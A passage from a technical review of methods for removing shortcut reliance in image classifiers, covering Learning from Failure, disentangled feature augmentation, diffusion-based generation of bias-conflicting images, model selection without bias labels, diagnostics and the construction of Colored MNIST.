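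A practitioner may wrongly suspect a shortcut, so Ciranni and colleagues also applied both versions to CIFAR-10 without adding a shortcut. The two versions scored 84.2% and 83.9%, slightly above the 83.3% from plain training.

The approach relies on synthetic images being at least as biased as the real ones. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier work, shows that this depends on the generation settings. The researchers varied only these settings and kept the trained diffusion models fixed. The share of aligned images rose with the number of generation steps and with the guidance strength, which controls how closely an image follows its class label. With few steps or weak guidance, the share could fall below that in the training data. When they prompted Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for portraits of lawyers,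 94.9% to 98.7% showed men, depending on the number of steps.

Many generation steps therefore seem preferable for training f_B. Stronger guidance isn't clearly better, since Ciranni and colleagues obtained 91.6% on Waterbirds with a strength of 1 and between 87.1% and 89.9% with strengths of 0, 2, 3 and 5. They also had two people check the synthetic images for the shortcut. It takes a few minutes to count how many of a hundred images contain the shortcut, and doing so could prevent a failed training run.

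### When the extra work is worthwhile

A single biased network can still be enough. *Bias In, Bias Out?* trains one on CelebA for one epoch and uses its predictions as shortcut labels. Its reported results are competitive with LfF and LWBC, although they come from the three best random seeds.

Filtering is the easiest improvement to add, since it lengthens training by only about 10% and worked with the same vote and threshold on all four data sets. On Dogs & Cats, it lowered the share of held-out conflicting samples that f_B classified correctly from 36.3% to 13.4%, and f_D gained 9.8 points. There is less to gain if f_B already gets nearly all of these samples wrong.

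The number of conflicting samples is a less reliable guide to how much the filter helps. When 5% of the images conflicted, the filter added only 0.4 points on Colored MNIST but 5.7 on BFFHQ. In that BFFHQ experiment, LfF alone scored 79.8%, below plain training's 82.9%, and the filter raised LfF's score to 85.5%.

A practitioner can also run the vote on the hand-labelled training samples from the earlier check. If the vote keeps about half of the bias-conflicting samples, as on BAR, or discards many of the bias-aligned ones, the benefit will probably be small.

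A committee makes most sense when good frozen features are available. The program can compute and store the features once, so training 40 two-layer classifiers on them takes little compute. Most of the effort then goes into tuning and into obtaining labelled validation images.

A classifier on frozen features can also be debiased without a biased network. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, search for images from different classes that a pretrained network represents as very similar. On UrbanCars, a dataset of car images in which both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts, 94.8% of the most similar pairs shared at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. Their method learns a single linear transformation of the features that moves such pairs apart and keeps images of the same class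 together. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.2%, compared with 38.7% for a linear classifier on the original features. For frozen features, this method is probably worth trying before building a committee, especially if the data may contain more than one shortcut.

Synthesis is the slowest option because it usually requires training a diffusion model first. A pretrained generator would save that time but may not suit the data. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* uses a pretrained generator to create additional conflicting images, and notes that medical and low-resolution images are likely to be difficult. Generating images for f_B is therefore mainly worth considering when f_B still memorises conflicting samples after filtering and the training set is large enough for a diffusion model to learn what the classes look like.

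## Creating new combinations by swapping features between images

Weighting makes the conflicting images count for more but doesn't add new ones. On the 99% version of Colored MNIST, f_D can memorise the six or seven red 7s, whatever their weight. The aligned images include thousands of other 7s in varied handwriting, but these are all green. Several methods therefore combine the shapes in the aligned images with other colours, either by mixing features inside the network or by making new images.

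### Variety and frequency

In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) measured how much added variety would help. They trained networks on batches of 256 images and separately varied the pool of conflicting images and the number of them in each batch. The pool came from a data set with either 1% or 5% conflicting images, and each batch contained either 2 (about 1%) or 128 (50%) of them. The table gives unbiased accuracy, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets.

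| Pool of conflicting images | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied (5% data set) | 50% | 83.77% (2.03) | 46.99% (0.82) |
| Varied (5% data set) | 1% | 77.97% (6.00) | 36.66% (0.55) |
| Narrow (1% data set) | 50% | 67.19% (1.99) | 33.08% (0.80) |
| Narrow (1% data set) | 1% | 49.91% (4.22) | 23.98% (0.00) |

On Colored MNIST, the narrow pool holds 491 conflicting images and the varied pool holds 2,449. Over a thousand batches, a network that draws 128 images per batch from the narrow pool trains on each one about 260 times. A network that draws two per batch from the varied pool trains on each one less than once on average, yet it scored almost 11 points higher. Compared with the bottom row, a pool five times as large added 28 points, while 64 times as many conflicting images per batch added 17. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the same changes added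 13 and 9 points.

Weighting samples is like giving them a larger share of each batch, so it can provide only the smaller of these gains. But the varied pool consisted of real images, so the experiment doesn't show that artificial combinations would work as well.

### How DFA swaps features

Lee and colleagues designed disentangled feature augmentation (DFA) to get this variety from the aligned images. DFA keeps LfF's weight W and its two loss functions but separates each network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier. Training works as follows:

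1. The intrinsic encoder E_i turns each image into a vector z_i, meant to describe the digit's shape. The bias encoder E_b turns it into a vector z_b, meant to describe its colour.
2. The program joins the two into one vector, z = [z_i; z_b]. Both classifiers, C_i and C_b, read all of z and predict the class.
3. C_b trains with GCE and C_i with cross-entropy times W, where W compares the two classifiers' losses as in LfF.
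4. The program blocks some of the gradients. The loss of C_i updates C_i and E_i but not E_b, and the loss of C_b updates C_b and E_b but not E_i.
5. After 10,000 iterations, the program also starts to shuffle the z_b vectors at random within each batch. Each image keeps its own z_i but gets the colour vector of another image, which gives z_swap = [z_i; z̃_b].
6. From then on, both classifiers train on the swapped vectors as well as the original ones.

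If y is an image's label and ỹ is the label of the image that supplied the colour vector, the losses are

L_dis = W × CE(C_i(z), y) + λ_dis × GCE(C_b(z), y)

L_swap = W × CE(C_i(z_swap), y) + λ_b × GCE(C_b(z_swap), ỹ)

L_total = L_dis + λ_swap × L_swap.

Suppose a batch contains a red 3 and a green 7, both aligned, and the shuffle gives the red 3 the colour vector of the green 7. The swapped vector describes a green 3, which is rare in the training set. C_i has to predict 3, the label of the image that supplied the shape, and C_b has to predict 7, the label of the one that supplied the colour. Before the swap, C_i could have used z_b, because red nearly always meant 3. After the swap, z_b no longer helps predict 3, so C_i learns to ignore it.

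With ten classes, about nine in ten swaps pair a digit with another digit's colour. A batch of 256 that started with two or three conflicting images therefore yields about 230 conflicting combinations. With two classes, as in BFFHQ, only about half of the swaps produce a conflicting combination.

W still comes from the original image, so a swapped vector gets a small weight if its shape comes from an aligned image. But there are so many of these vectors that, with the weights from the earlier batch of 100 images, the 99 aligned images would together supply about 83% of the total weight in the first term of L_swap.

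The published equations use the same symbol for λ_b and λ_swap, but the appendix lists separate values for λ_dis, λ_b and λ_swap. These appear to be 10, 10 and 1, respectively, for Colored MNIST and 2, 2 and 0.1 for BFFHQ. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, they depend on the share of conflicting images, which a practitioner without shortcut labels doesn't know.

DFA also takes about twice as much computation per prediction as LfF. C_i takes z_b as input even at test time, so the practitioner has to keep and run both encoders.

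### What the delay contributes

Early in training, z_b still contains some of the shape and z_i some of the colour, so a swap produces a mixture of features with a misleading label. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of delaying the swaps by adding the parts of DFA one at a time. Bias-conflicting images made up 1% of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.5% of BFFHQ. The BFFHQ scores are accuracies on bias-conflicting images.

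| Training | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.09% (2.88) | 25.82% (0.33) | 56.87% (2.69) |
| Two encoders, no swapping | 74.03% (2.40) | 27.73% (1.02) | 59.40% (2.46) |
| Swapping from the start | 72.29% (3.82) | 32.81% (2.47) | 61.27% (3.26) |
| Swapping after 10,000 iterations | 81.73% (2.34) | 52.31% (1.00) | 63.87% (0.31) |

On Colored MNIST, most of the improvement over plain training came without swapping, and delayed swapping added nearly eight points. The paper concludes that swapping from the start makes the results worse, but they got worse only on Colored MNIST, where the drop of 1.7 points was smaller than the variation between runs. On the other two data sets, immediate swapping was better than none, and delayed swapping was better still.

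The 52.31% for Corrupted CIFAR-10 conflicts with the paper's main results, which list 36.49% for the full method at the same 1% ratio. Both tables have the same figures for plain training (25.82%) and for DFA on the other two data sets, so a different test set probably doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is more plausible because a third table, on the separation of the vectors, lists 35.63% for the same data. If 36.49% is correct, the delay added about 4 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 instead of 20.

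The delay of 10,000 iterations may also be too long for small data sets. On Colored MNIST, it is about 47 passes through the data. With 2,000 images and batches of 64, it would be about 320 passes, and by then both encoders could have memorised the conflicting images.

### Testing whether the vectors are separate

If C_i relies on shape alone, replacing an image's colour vector shouldn't affect C_i's accuracy. Lee and colleagues checked this on test data and ran the corresponding check on C_b, measuring how often it identified the shortcut.

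| Data set | C_i on the class: original, swapped | C_b on the shortcut: original, swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 76.08%, 71.40% | 98.07%, 94.29% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.63%, 35.14% | 74.16%, 76.46% |
| BFFHQ | 57.40%, 58.40% | 49.00%, 51.60% |

The Colored MNIST results are good evidence of separation, although the drop of almost five points shows that C_i still used z_b a little. When the researchers trained a decoder to turn the vectors back into images, swapping z_b changed the colour but not the digit.

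The BFFHQ results are much weaker evidence. C_b identified gender with about chance accuracy, so z_b apparently gave it little information about gender. Swapping an uninformative vector would leave C_i's accuracy unchanged whether or not DFA had separated gender from age. The researchers acknowledge in their appendix that complete separation remains difficult, particularly for complex, correlated features such as age and gender.

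In a later comparison consistent with this, *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* trained both methods with 1% conflicting images. DFA scored three points higher than LfF on Colored MNIST, but three points lower on BFFHQ and six lower on Dogs & Cats. Once the voting filter had improved the biased network, the gaps shrank to less than two points on all three datasets. For photographs, improving f_B is therefore probably a better first step than adding swapping.

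### What swapping assumes

DFA needs a shortcut that the encoders can separate from the class. Hairstyle, for example, can indicate both age and gender. If E_b captures it as part of gender, the swap removes evidence that C_i could have used to predict age.

The shortcut also has to be able to vary independently of the class. Any digit can have any colour, but a photograph of someone fishing nearly always shows water, so a vector that combines fishing with a dry indoor scene may not correspond to any real picture. Training on many such vectors could teach the classifier to ignore something that helps define the class.

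The method still depends on the conflicting images, because only they require E_i to learn shape. When Seo and colleagues trained DFA on a version of Colored MNIST with no conflicting images, it scored 100% on aligned test images and 0.81% on conflicting ones. Swapping can't correct this, because if z_i also encodes colour, C_i can recognise the 3 by the red in z_i and ignore the green in the borrowed z_b.

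### Editing existing pictures

Creating the new combinations as images avoids having to separate features inside the classifier. *BiaSwap* (2021) used an image-translation network to transfer the shortcut from one training image to another. The paper reports difficulty with complex combinations of shortcuts and with small training sets. Recent methods use pretrained image generators, which add outside knowledge of what objects look like.

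BiasEdit, the method of Seo and colleagues, creates conflicting images by giving an image editor written instructions to change either the shortcut or the class. In BFFHQ, where most young people are women, one instruction changes the shortcut but keeps the label by turning a young woman into a young man, while another changes the label but keeps the shortcut by turning her into an old woman. Each original yields one edit of each kind, which triples the training set, and the classifier then trains on it as usual.

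The researchers also tried generating new images from captions instead of editing existing ones. The original training images were all aligned. The table gives the average of aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy.

| Training images | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 50.26% | 68.64% | 58.67% | 58.42% |
| Originals and generated images | 69.05% | 62.02% | 61.79% | 62.02% |
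| Originals and edited images | 93.95% | 80.70% | 77.98% | 74.88% |

Generated faces lowered accuracy on BFFHQ by almost seven points. They differed from the originals in pose, camera angle and other details that a caption doesn't capture, whereas editing kept most of these details. The larger training set doesn't explain the improvement from editing, because a random subset of the originals and edits, no larger than the original set, gave nearly the same accuracy on three of the four data sets. On the fourth, Dogs & Cats, accuracy fell by five points.

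The gain was smaller on web photographs of doctors and nurses, where gender is the shortcut. Accuracy on bias-conflicting images rose from 43.98% to 53.08%, and accuracy on bias-aligned images fell from 92.42% to 88.34%. Together, finding the shortcut and editing the images take up to 50 GB of graphics memory.

An image editor can also introduce its own shortcuts. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided editors rely on correlations in their training data, so even a small edit can change other features. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a method that changes a person's gender along with their hair colour. On CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for hair colour, such an edit would turn a blond woman into a dark-haired man, producing another aligned image.

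### Replacing the object and keeping the background

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, change only the object in an image. They choose the training images on which an ordinary classifier has the lowest loss, since these are mostly aligned. A segmentation model marks the object, and a diffusion model replaces it with one of the other class, so a landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest. They first learn a new word for each class from 20 to 40 images, to show the diffusion model what that class looks like.

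Many of the generated images are unusable, so they keep an image only if it passes two tests. The ordinary classifier must give the old class a lower probability than its average for real images of that class, and the repainted region must contribute enough to the score for the new class. On Waterbirds, this filtering removed 924 of 2,412 images and raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0%. On MetaShift, a set of photographs in which furniture and other objects are shortcuts for classifying cats and dogs, it removed about three quarters of the dogs repainted as cats, often because the dog was tiny or missing in the original. On CelebA, the segmentation model had trouble finding the hair of people who were bald or wore hats.

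The filter has its own weakness because it relies on the classifier that learned the shortcut. If that classifier used only the background, it would label even a perfectly painted waterbird in a forest as a landbird, and the image would fail the first test.

*Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) uses a related approach but learns separate words for the object, the things around it and the background, and combines them to generate new scenes. It filters the results with a pretrained object detector, which doesn't depend on the biased classifier.

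### Generating images for rare groups

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) does not need shortcut labels or a description of the shortcut. It groups the images of each class by visual similarity, using features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. On Waterbirds this produced 180 clusters, and on average about 94% of the images in a cluster shared the same kind of background. SAGE then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion with a new word for each cluster and generates the most images for the rarest clusters, until there are as many synthetic images as real ones.

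Targeting the rare clusters matters. The table gives worst-group accuracy for an ordinary classifier trained on each set of images.

| Training images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Plus ordinary Stable Diffusion images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Plus SAGE images | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |

These gains of four to six points are modest, and the accuracy of plain training on Waterbirds varied by about four points between runs. Adding too few synthetic images may lower accuracy. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 65.9% with a quarter as many synthetic images as real ones.

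Most of SAGE's improvement comes from a second step. The researchers freeze all but the last layer of the classifier and retrain that layer on a small synthetic set with equal numbers of images from each group of similar clusters. Even without synthetic images in the main training set, this step raised the three scores to 85.9%, 79.5% and 73.4%. The complete method reached 89.5%, 85.7% and 79.1%.

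To further test the role of variety in the second step, the researchers replaced the synthetic set with real training images, using the same groups and the same number of images from each. Worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, 69.0% and 67.9%, five to eleven points lower than with the synthetic images.

### Costs and gains

In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use shortcut labels to sort the training images into groups, then divide each group into clusters. They fine-tune a separate generator for every cluster, train a classifier on equal numbers of synthetic images from each group, and retrain its last layer on the real data. The table compares this method with the other two diffusion methods. Each accuracy cell gives a paper's worst-group accuracy, first with its own plain training and then with its method.

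| Method | Shortcut labels needed | Reported cost, Waterbirds and CelebA | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainting the object (Yazdan Parast and colleagues) | Validation set | 1 and 5 hours of generation on an A100 | 74.6%, 93.0% | 42.2%, 85.8% |
| SAGE | None | About 17 and 152 GPU-hours on RTX 4090s | 73.2%, 89.5% | 44.6%, 85.7% |
| One generator per cluster (Basu and colleagues) | Training set | 12 and 80 fine-tuned generators | 63.7%, 88.1% | 47.8%, 84.1% |

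Repainting appears to take the least time, but its hours exclude training the new words, and the researchers tuned its settings on labelled validation images. Fine-tuning the generator takes most of SAGE's time. DFA needs no generator, so it is the easiest to try when a data set has some conflicting images and a simple shortcut such as colour.

Generation is most useful when conflicting images are almost absent. Basu and colleagues made 99.9% of the training images aligned and created the missing groups with generators trained on aligned images. For example, they created blond men with a generator trained on blond women. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.2%, only four points below the result on the original data. The accuracy of Group DRO, which needs the same labels but reuses the few real conflicting images, fell from 91.4% to 23.5%.

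The same approach did less well on UTKFace, a face dataset where age is the shortcut for gender. At 99.9% alignment, it reached 60.5%, against 67.8% for images from Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning. The researchers found that many of the generated faces meant to conflict with the shortcut were irrelevant or unlike the real data. As with synthetic images for f_B, it is worth inspecting a sample before training, here to check both the label and the shortcut.

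## Choosing settings and spotting failure without bias labels

LfF trains without shortcut labels, but developers still have to choose q, the learning rate and when to stop. They usually keep the model with the highest accuracy on validation data. If those data contain the same shortcut as the training set, this favours models that rely on it.

Suppose a developer compares two hypothetical classifiers for Colored MNIST on 10,000 validation images, of which 9,900 are aligned.

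| Measure | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on aligned images | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy on conflicting images | 45% | 80% |
| Ordinary validation accuracy | 99.45% | 94.85% |
| Unbiased accuracy | 50.5% | 81.5% |

Ordinary validation accuracy is 4.6 points higher for A, although B is 31 points more accurate when colour doesn't predict the digit. The published LfF network is about 72% accurate on aligned images, so its ordinary validation accuracy would also be about 72%. That is even lower than B's, and plain training would score more than 99%.

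### How the papers chose their settings

Nam and colleagues took q = 0.7 from earlier work and kept the same decay for their loss averages, so they did not fit these two values to their test data. But they don't explain how they chose the number of epochs. They also describe no separate validation set, and for CelebA they test on the official validation images. If they compared settings at all, they probably did so on their test data, which would make their reported results somewhat optimistic.

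Reviewer 2 of the paper by Nam and colleagues objected more broadly that researchers who keep evaluating a method on known shortcuts will drift towards designs that suit those shortcuts, even if they never formally tune a setting. The reviewer asked whether the settings would transfer to new data, tasks and architectures. *EMO-Debias* later used both values of 0.7 unchanged for speech emotion recognition. With one of its two pretrained speech models, LfF reduced the gap in true-positive rate between men and women by only 0.01 on each data set. The study tested no other values, so we can't tell whether the settings or the method was at fault.

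*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* states that all its settings are the same for every data set. This is true of the voting filter, but the learning rate ranges from 0.01 to 0.00001. Its scores are the best that each run reached on the test data, so they are partly luck. If accuracy at 50 checkpoints varied independently around a constant level, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would be about 4.5 points above that level on average. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints have similar accuracy, so the inflation is probably smaller.

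Reporting the best score also hides any decline late in training, and extending a run can never lower that score. When the researchers gave LfF 10% more iterations, its score rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points on the three photograph data sets, but some of that gain may come from having more checkpoints to choose from. The paper reports the best score for every method, so its comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than its absolute scores.

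For CelebA and BAR, Kim and colleagues chose LWBC's settings and stopping point using accuracy on bias-conflicting validation images. The results on these two datasets therefore show how well LWBC can work when shortcut labels are available for validation. For ImageNet-9 and for NICO, a set of animal photographs in which the surroundings are the shortcut, they used ordinary validation accuracy.

Choosing settings only by accuracy on bias-conflicting images could favour a two-class network that has learned the shortcut in reverse, a risk Luo and colleagues describe. This did not happen on CelebA, where LWBC's unbiased accuracy of 88.9% and conflicting accuracy of 87.2% imply about 91% accuracy on aligned images.

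Researchers still commonly use group labels to select models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's final checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that train without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but a user without group labels couldn't select a checkpoint this way.

### How much the settings matter

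Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, used the same procedure to tune LfF, six other methods and plain training. For LfF, they searched over the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large network weights), then tried five values of q. They chose settings by unbiased validation accuracy, which requires shortcut labels.

The best q was 0.1 on CelebA, 0.5 on Biased MNIST (their set of digits with seven shortcuts) and 0.7 on GQA-OOD (a visual question answering data set). They could not reproduce the published LfF result on CelebA. With q = 0.7, LfF classified 86% of the blond men correctly but had low accuracy on the other three groups. Even with q = 0.1, its unbiased accuracy was 77.8%, below the 80.3% for plain training. Nam and colleagues had reported 84.2% for LfF and 70.3% for plain training.

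The two studies' results for plain training differ by ten points, which suggests that a better-tuned baseline explains part of the reversal. The studies also used different optimisers for it, and Shrestha and colleagues ran each CelebA model only once, so the 2.5-point deficit is weak evidence that LfF does harm. The results are better evidence that q = 0.7 is not a safe default.

To test how selection depends on the validation data, they used a score that can give rare groups more or less influence:

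Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α Acc_g / Σ p_g^α.

Here p_g is the share of the data in group g, and Acc_g is the accuracy on that group. The score equals ordinary accuracy when α is 1 and unbiased accuracy when α is 0, and negative values of α favour the rare groups. Of the two candidates above, B scores higher when α is below about 0.61, and A scores higher above that.

The researchers trained nine versions of each method, with different learning rates and weight decays, and selected among them using values of α from −1 to 2. On CelebA, LfF's accuracy varied widely for both blond men and the other groups. On Biased MNIST, nearly every method worked best with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.00001, and did much worse with other values. The learning rate therefore deserves at least as much attention as q.

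### Selection without shortcut labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods, including LfF, on 12 data sets. They found that selecting models by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one class, was "surprisingly effective". This rule needs only ordinary class labels.

Worst-class accuracy helps when most of the errors caused by the shortcut are in one class. In the study by Shrestha and colleagues, plain training on CelebA gave an accuracy of 43% for blond men and 83% for blond women, but at least 95% for people with other hair colours. Relying on gender therefore lowers accuracy on the blond class. On Colored MNIST, however, every digit has about the same share of conflicting images. If A and B make their errors evenly across digits, their worst-class scores are again 99.45% and 94.85%, and the rule selects A.

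Other researchers replace the missing bias labels with groups found automatically. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images by visual features, assigns the validation images to the same clusters, and uses the resulting groups to choose settings.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro et al., 2023) uses a biased network's predictions, in place of the shortcut's value, to group images. If 3s are usually red, the biased network will probably classify a red 7 as a 3, so the image goes into the group "labelled 7, predicted 3". Accuracy measured with all such groups weighted equally approximates unbiased accuracy, and it can be used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. With this approach, the paper's own method matched or outperformed methods that used shortcut labels for validation.

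Their biased network is a linear classifier on frozen, self-supervised features, so the groups stay the same for every candidate. LfF's f_B changes with q and training time, so if each candidate's f_B defined the groups, a poor f_B could make its candidate look good. A practitioner could instead train one f_B, check it on labelled samples, freeze it and use it to score all candidates. With only 100 conflicting validation images for 90 pairs of digit and colour, many groups would be empty or contain a single image. Using just two groups, the images that f_B classifies correctly and those it doesn't, would give a cruder but more stable score.

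Ordinary validation accuracy is enough for choosing settings if the validation data lack the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds validation set so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so mean accuracy on that set already penalises reliance on the background. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports strong worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after selecting by mean validation accuracy, without group labels. It limits its conclusion to validation data that represent the test data.

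*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) removes the need to search for a stopping point by looking for conflicting samples after training has converged, when loss no longer separates them from aligned ones. The method applies a fixed perturbation to each training image and checks whether the prediction changes. Aligned images follow a rule that many images share, so their predictions rarely change, while predictions for conflicting images, which the network has fitted individually, change far more often. Rebalancing the training data with the detected samples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. Users would still have to choose settings for the second round of training.

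### A diagnostic with a small labelled probe set

To confirm that the biased network learned the suspected shortcut, the practitioner needs a probe set, a small collection of hand-labelled aligned and conflicting samples. None of these substitutes can confirm it. The practitioner can reuse the samples from the earlier check, but a few dozen are too few for comparing settings. Delzer and Bender found that model selection was unreliable when validation data had too few minority samples, even with true group labels. For a classifier whose true accuracy on conflicting samples is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 13 points with 10 such samples, 6 with 50 and 3 with 200.

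The procedure is as follows:

1. As in the earlier check, hold out half of each kind of probe sample and put the rest in the training set.
2. After each epoch, measure f_B's accuracy on the held-out aligned and conflicting samples.
3. Average the weight W over the conflicting training samples and over the aligned ones, and record the difference.
4. Measure f_D's accuracy on both kinds of held-out sample and on the conflicting samples in the training set.
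5. Near the end of training, look at the 100 training images with the largest weights.
6. Train a plain network on the same data and measure it on the same held-out samples.

Ideally, f_B classifies nearly all aligned samples correctly but few conflicting ones. The BiasEnsemble paper gives figures for comparison, all from training sets with 1% conflicting images. Its "biased test data" have about the same mix. Its unbiased test data contain only conflicting images, except on Colored MNIST, where a network that used only colour would score 10%.

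| Data set | f_B on biased test data | f_B on unbiased test data | Gap | Gap with voting filter | f_D's gain from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 88.4% | 15.0% | 73.4 | 85.8 | 4.4 |
| BFFHQ | 99.5% | 55.8% | 43.7 | 60.9 | 5.8 |
| Dogs & Cats | 96.2% | 36.3% | 59.9 | 80.9 | 9.8 |
| BAR | 98.3% | 69.1% | 29.3 | 42.5 | 3.2 |

The filter widened f_B's gap most on Dogs & Cats, where f_D also gained most. This supports using the gap as a warning sign, though four data sets are limited evidence. On Colored MNIST, f_B's 88.4% had a standard deviation of 14.6 points, so in some runs f_B had not fully learned even the colours.

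The difference in mean weight is harder to interpret. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) tracked LfF's weights and found that the conflicting samples' relative weight rose and then fell on Colored MNIST, but kept rising on Corrupted CIFAR-10. A fall can mean that f_B is learning the task, or that f_D has learned the aligned samples, which raises those samples' weights. The second explanation is more likely if f_B's accuracy on conflicting samples is stable.

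If the probe set influences the choice of settings, f_D's accuracy on it becomes optimistic, so the final evaluation needs other images.

### Failures and remedies

| Problem | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| f_B learns the task | Its accuracy on conflicting samples rises and the difference in weights shrinks | Shorter training for f_B, a higher q or the voting filter |
| f_B doesn't learn the shortcut | Its accuracy on aligned samples stays well below 100% | A lower q, longer training or another learning rate |
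| f_D loses accuracy on aligned samples | It scores far below plain training on them | A lower q or a minimum weight for every sample |
| Mislabelled samples take the large weights | Many of the 100 most heavily weighted images have wrong labels | Correcting or removing them, then retraining |
| f_D memorises the conflicting samples | It scores near 100% on those in the training set but much lower on held-out ones | Data augmentation, new combinations of features or earlier stopping |
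| f_D's training breaks down | Its loss jumps on both kinds of sample and stays high | A lower learning rate, and checking that no gradient flows through W |
| There is no shortcut to remove | Plain training does equally well on both kinds of sample | Keeping the plain network |

Some drop in accuracy on aligned samples is normal, since plain training gets part of its accuracy there from the shortcut. The acceptable drop depends on how often the shortcut will hold in use. Setting a minimum weight reduces the drop but also weakens the correction. In the earlier batch of 100 images, adding 0.05 to every weight would cut the conflicting image's share of the total from 17% to about 8%. This change to LfF is untested in the papers discussed here, so it needs checking on the probe set.

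Mislabelled images can easily outnumber conflicting ones. If 1% of the images conflict with the shortcut and 2% have wrong labels, f_B will fail on about two mislabelled images for every conflicting one. The inspection in step 5 comes late in training because mislabelled images get their largest weights once f_D has memorised them.

In the 2024 study of LfF's weights, f_D broke down on Colored MNIST when its cross-entropy suddenly rose into the hundreds for both aligned and conflicting samples and did not recover. Someone who looked only at final accuracy might blame the weighting rule or the shortcut, but the loss curve would show the jump immediately.

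Reviewer 3 of the original paper asked what LfF would do on training data without a shortcut, and expected f_B to learn the easy examples anyway, so that f_D would concentrate on the hard ones. LfF can also remove a feature that the task needs, such as colour in a colour classifier. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest comparing LfF with plain training to check whether f_B learned a real shortcut. This comparison needs unbiased data or the probe set, because LfF can score below plain training on biased validation data even when it works.

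### Training cost

The methods differ less in the cost of a single run than in the cost of tuning.

| Method | Training in addition to f_D | Search for settings |
|---|---|---|
| LfF | One biased network for the whole run | None described |
| LfF with voting filter | The same, plus five networks for 1,000 iterations each | One setting of the filter for all data sets |
| LWBC | A self-supervised network, then 30 or 40 two-layer classifiers | Up to 17,640 combinations on CelebA and 180 on BAR |

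In the BiasEnsemble experiments, the voting filter's short runs add only about 5% to the number of network updates, because LfF already updates two networks in every iteration. Collecting the votes takes some additional time. Averaging several debiased networks instead takes more computation, since all of them have to run for every prediction. It also helped less, reaching 78.7% on Colored MNIST and 74.7% on Dogs & Cats, compared with 81.2% and 81.5% with the filter.

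If each classifier in LWBC's committee has 512 inputs and 512 hidden units, one pass through 40 of them takes roughly 10 million multiplications, while a ResNet-18 takes about 1.8 billion on a full-sized photograph. Most of the computation therefore goes into the self-supervised network, which the practitioner trains only once per data set.

The numbers of combinations for LWBC come from multiplying how many values Kim and colleagues list for each setting, and they don't say that they tried every combination. Even a modest search takes far more compute than the voting filter. If Shrestha and colleagues tested every value they list, their search took 17 LfF runs, 12 for the learning rate and weight decay and 5 for q. Each run trains two networks, so the search trained 34.

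## Reading results on Colored MNIST and BAR

Many of the published scores for LfF and its successors come from Colored MNIST and BAR, the set of action photographs. These scores can't be put into one ranking because papers use the same two names for data sets with different images, train different networks on them, and sometimes copy results from one another without matching the conditions. On BAR, plain training alone scores between 35% and 83%, depending on the paper and on how many conflicting photographs the training set contains.

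### How Colored MNIST is built

Nam and colleagues used the same ten colours in all their experiments. Each colour is a set of red, green and blue values that serves as the mean of a three-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction. An aligned 7 gets a colour drawn from the distribution paired with 7, while a conflicting 7 gets one from any of the other nine distributions with equal probability. The researchers made versions with 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% conflicting images, and tried four values of σ from 0.005 to 0.05.

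The amount of noise made little difference to LfF, whose unbiased accuracy stayed between 72.5% and 75.9%. But at least one of the published figures must be wrong. At the first noise level, the paper reports an unbiased accuracy of 75.91% and a bias-conflicting accuracy of 68.03%. Conflicting images make up nine tenths of the unbiased test set, so f_D's accuracy on the aligned ones would have to be 147%.

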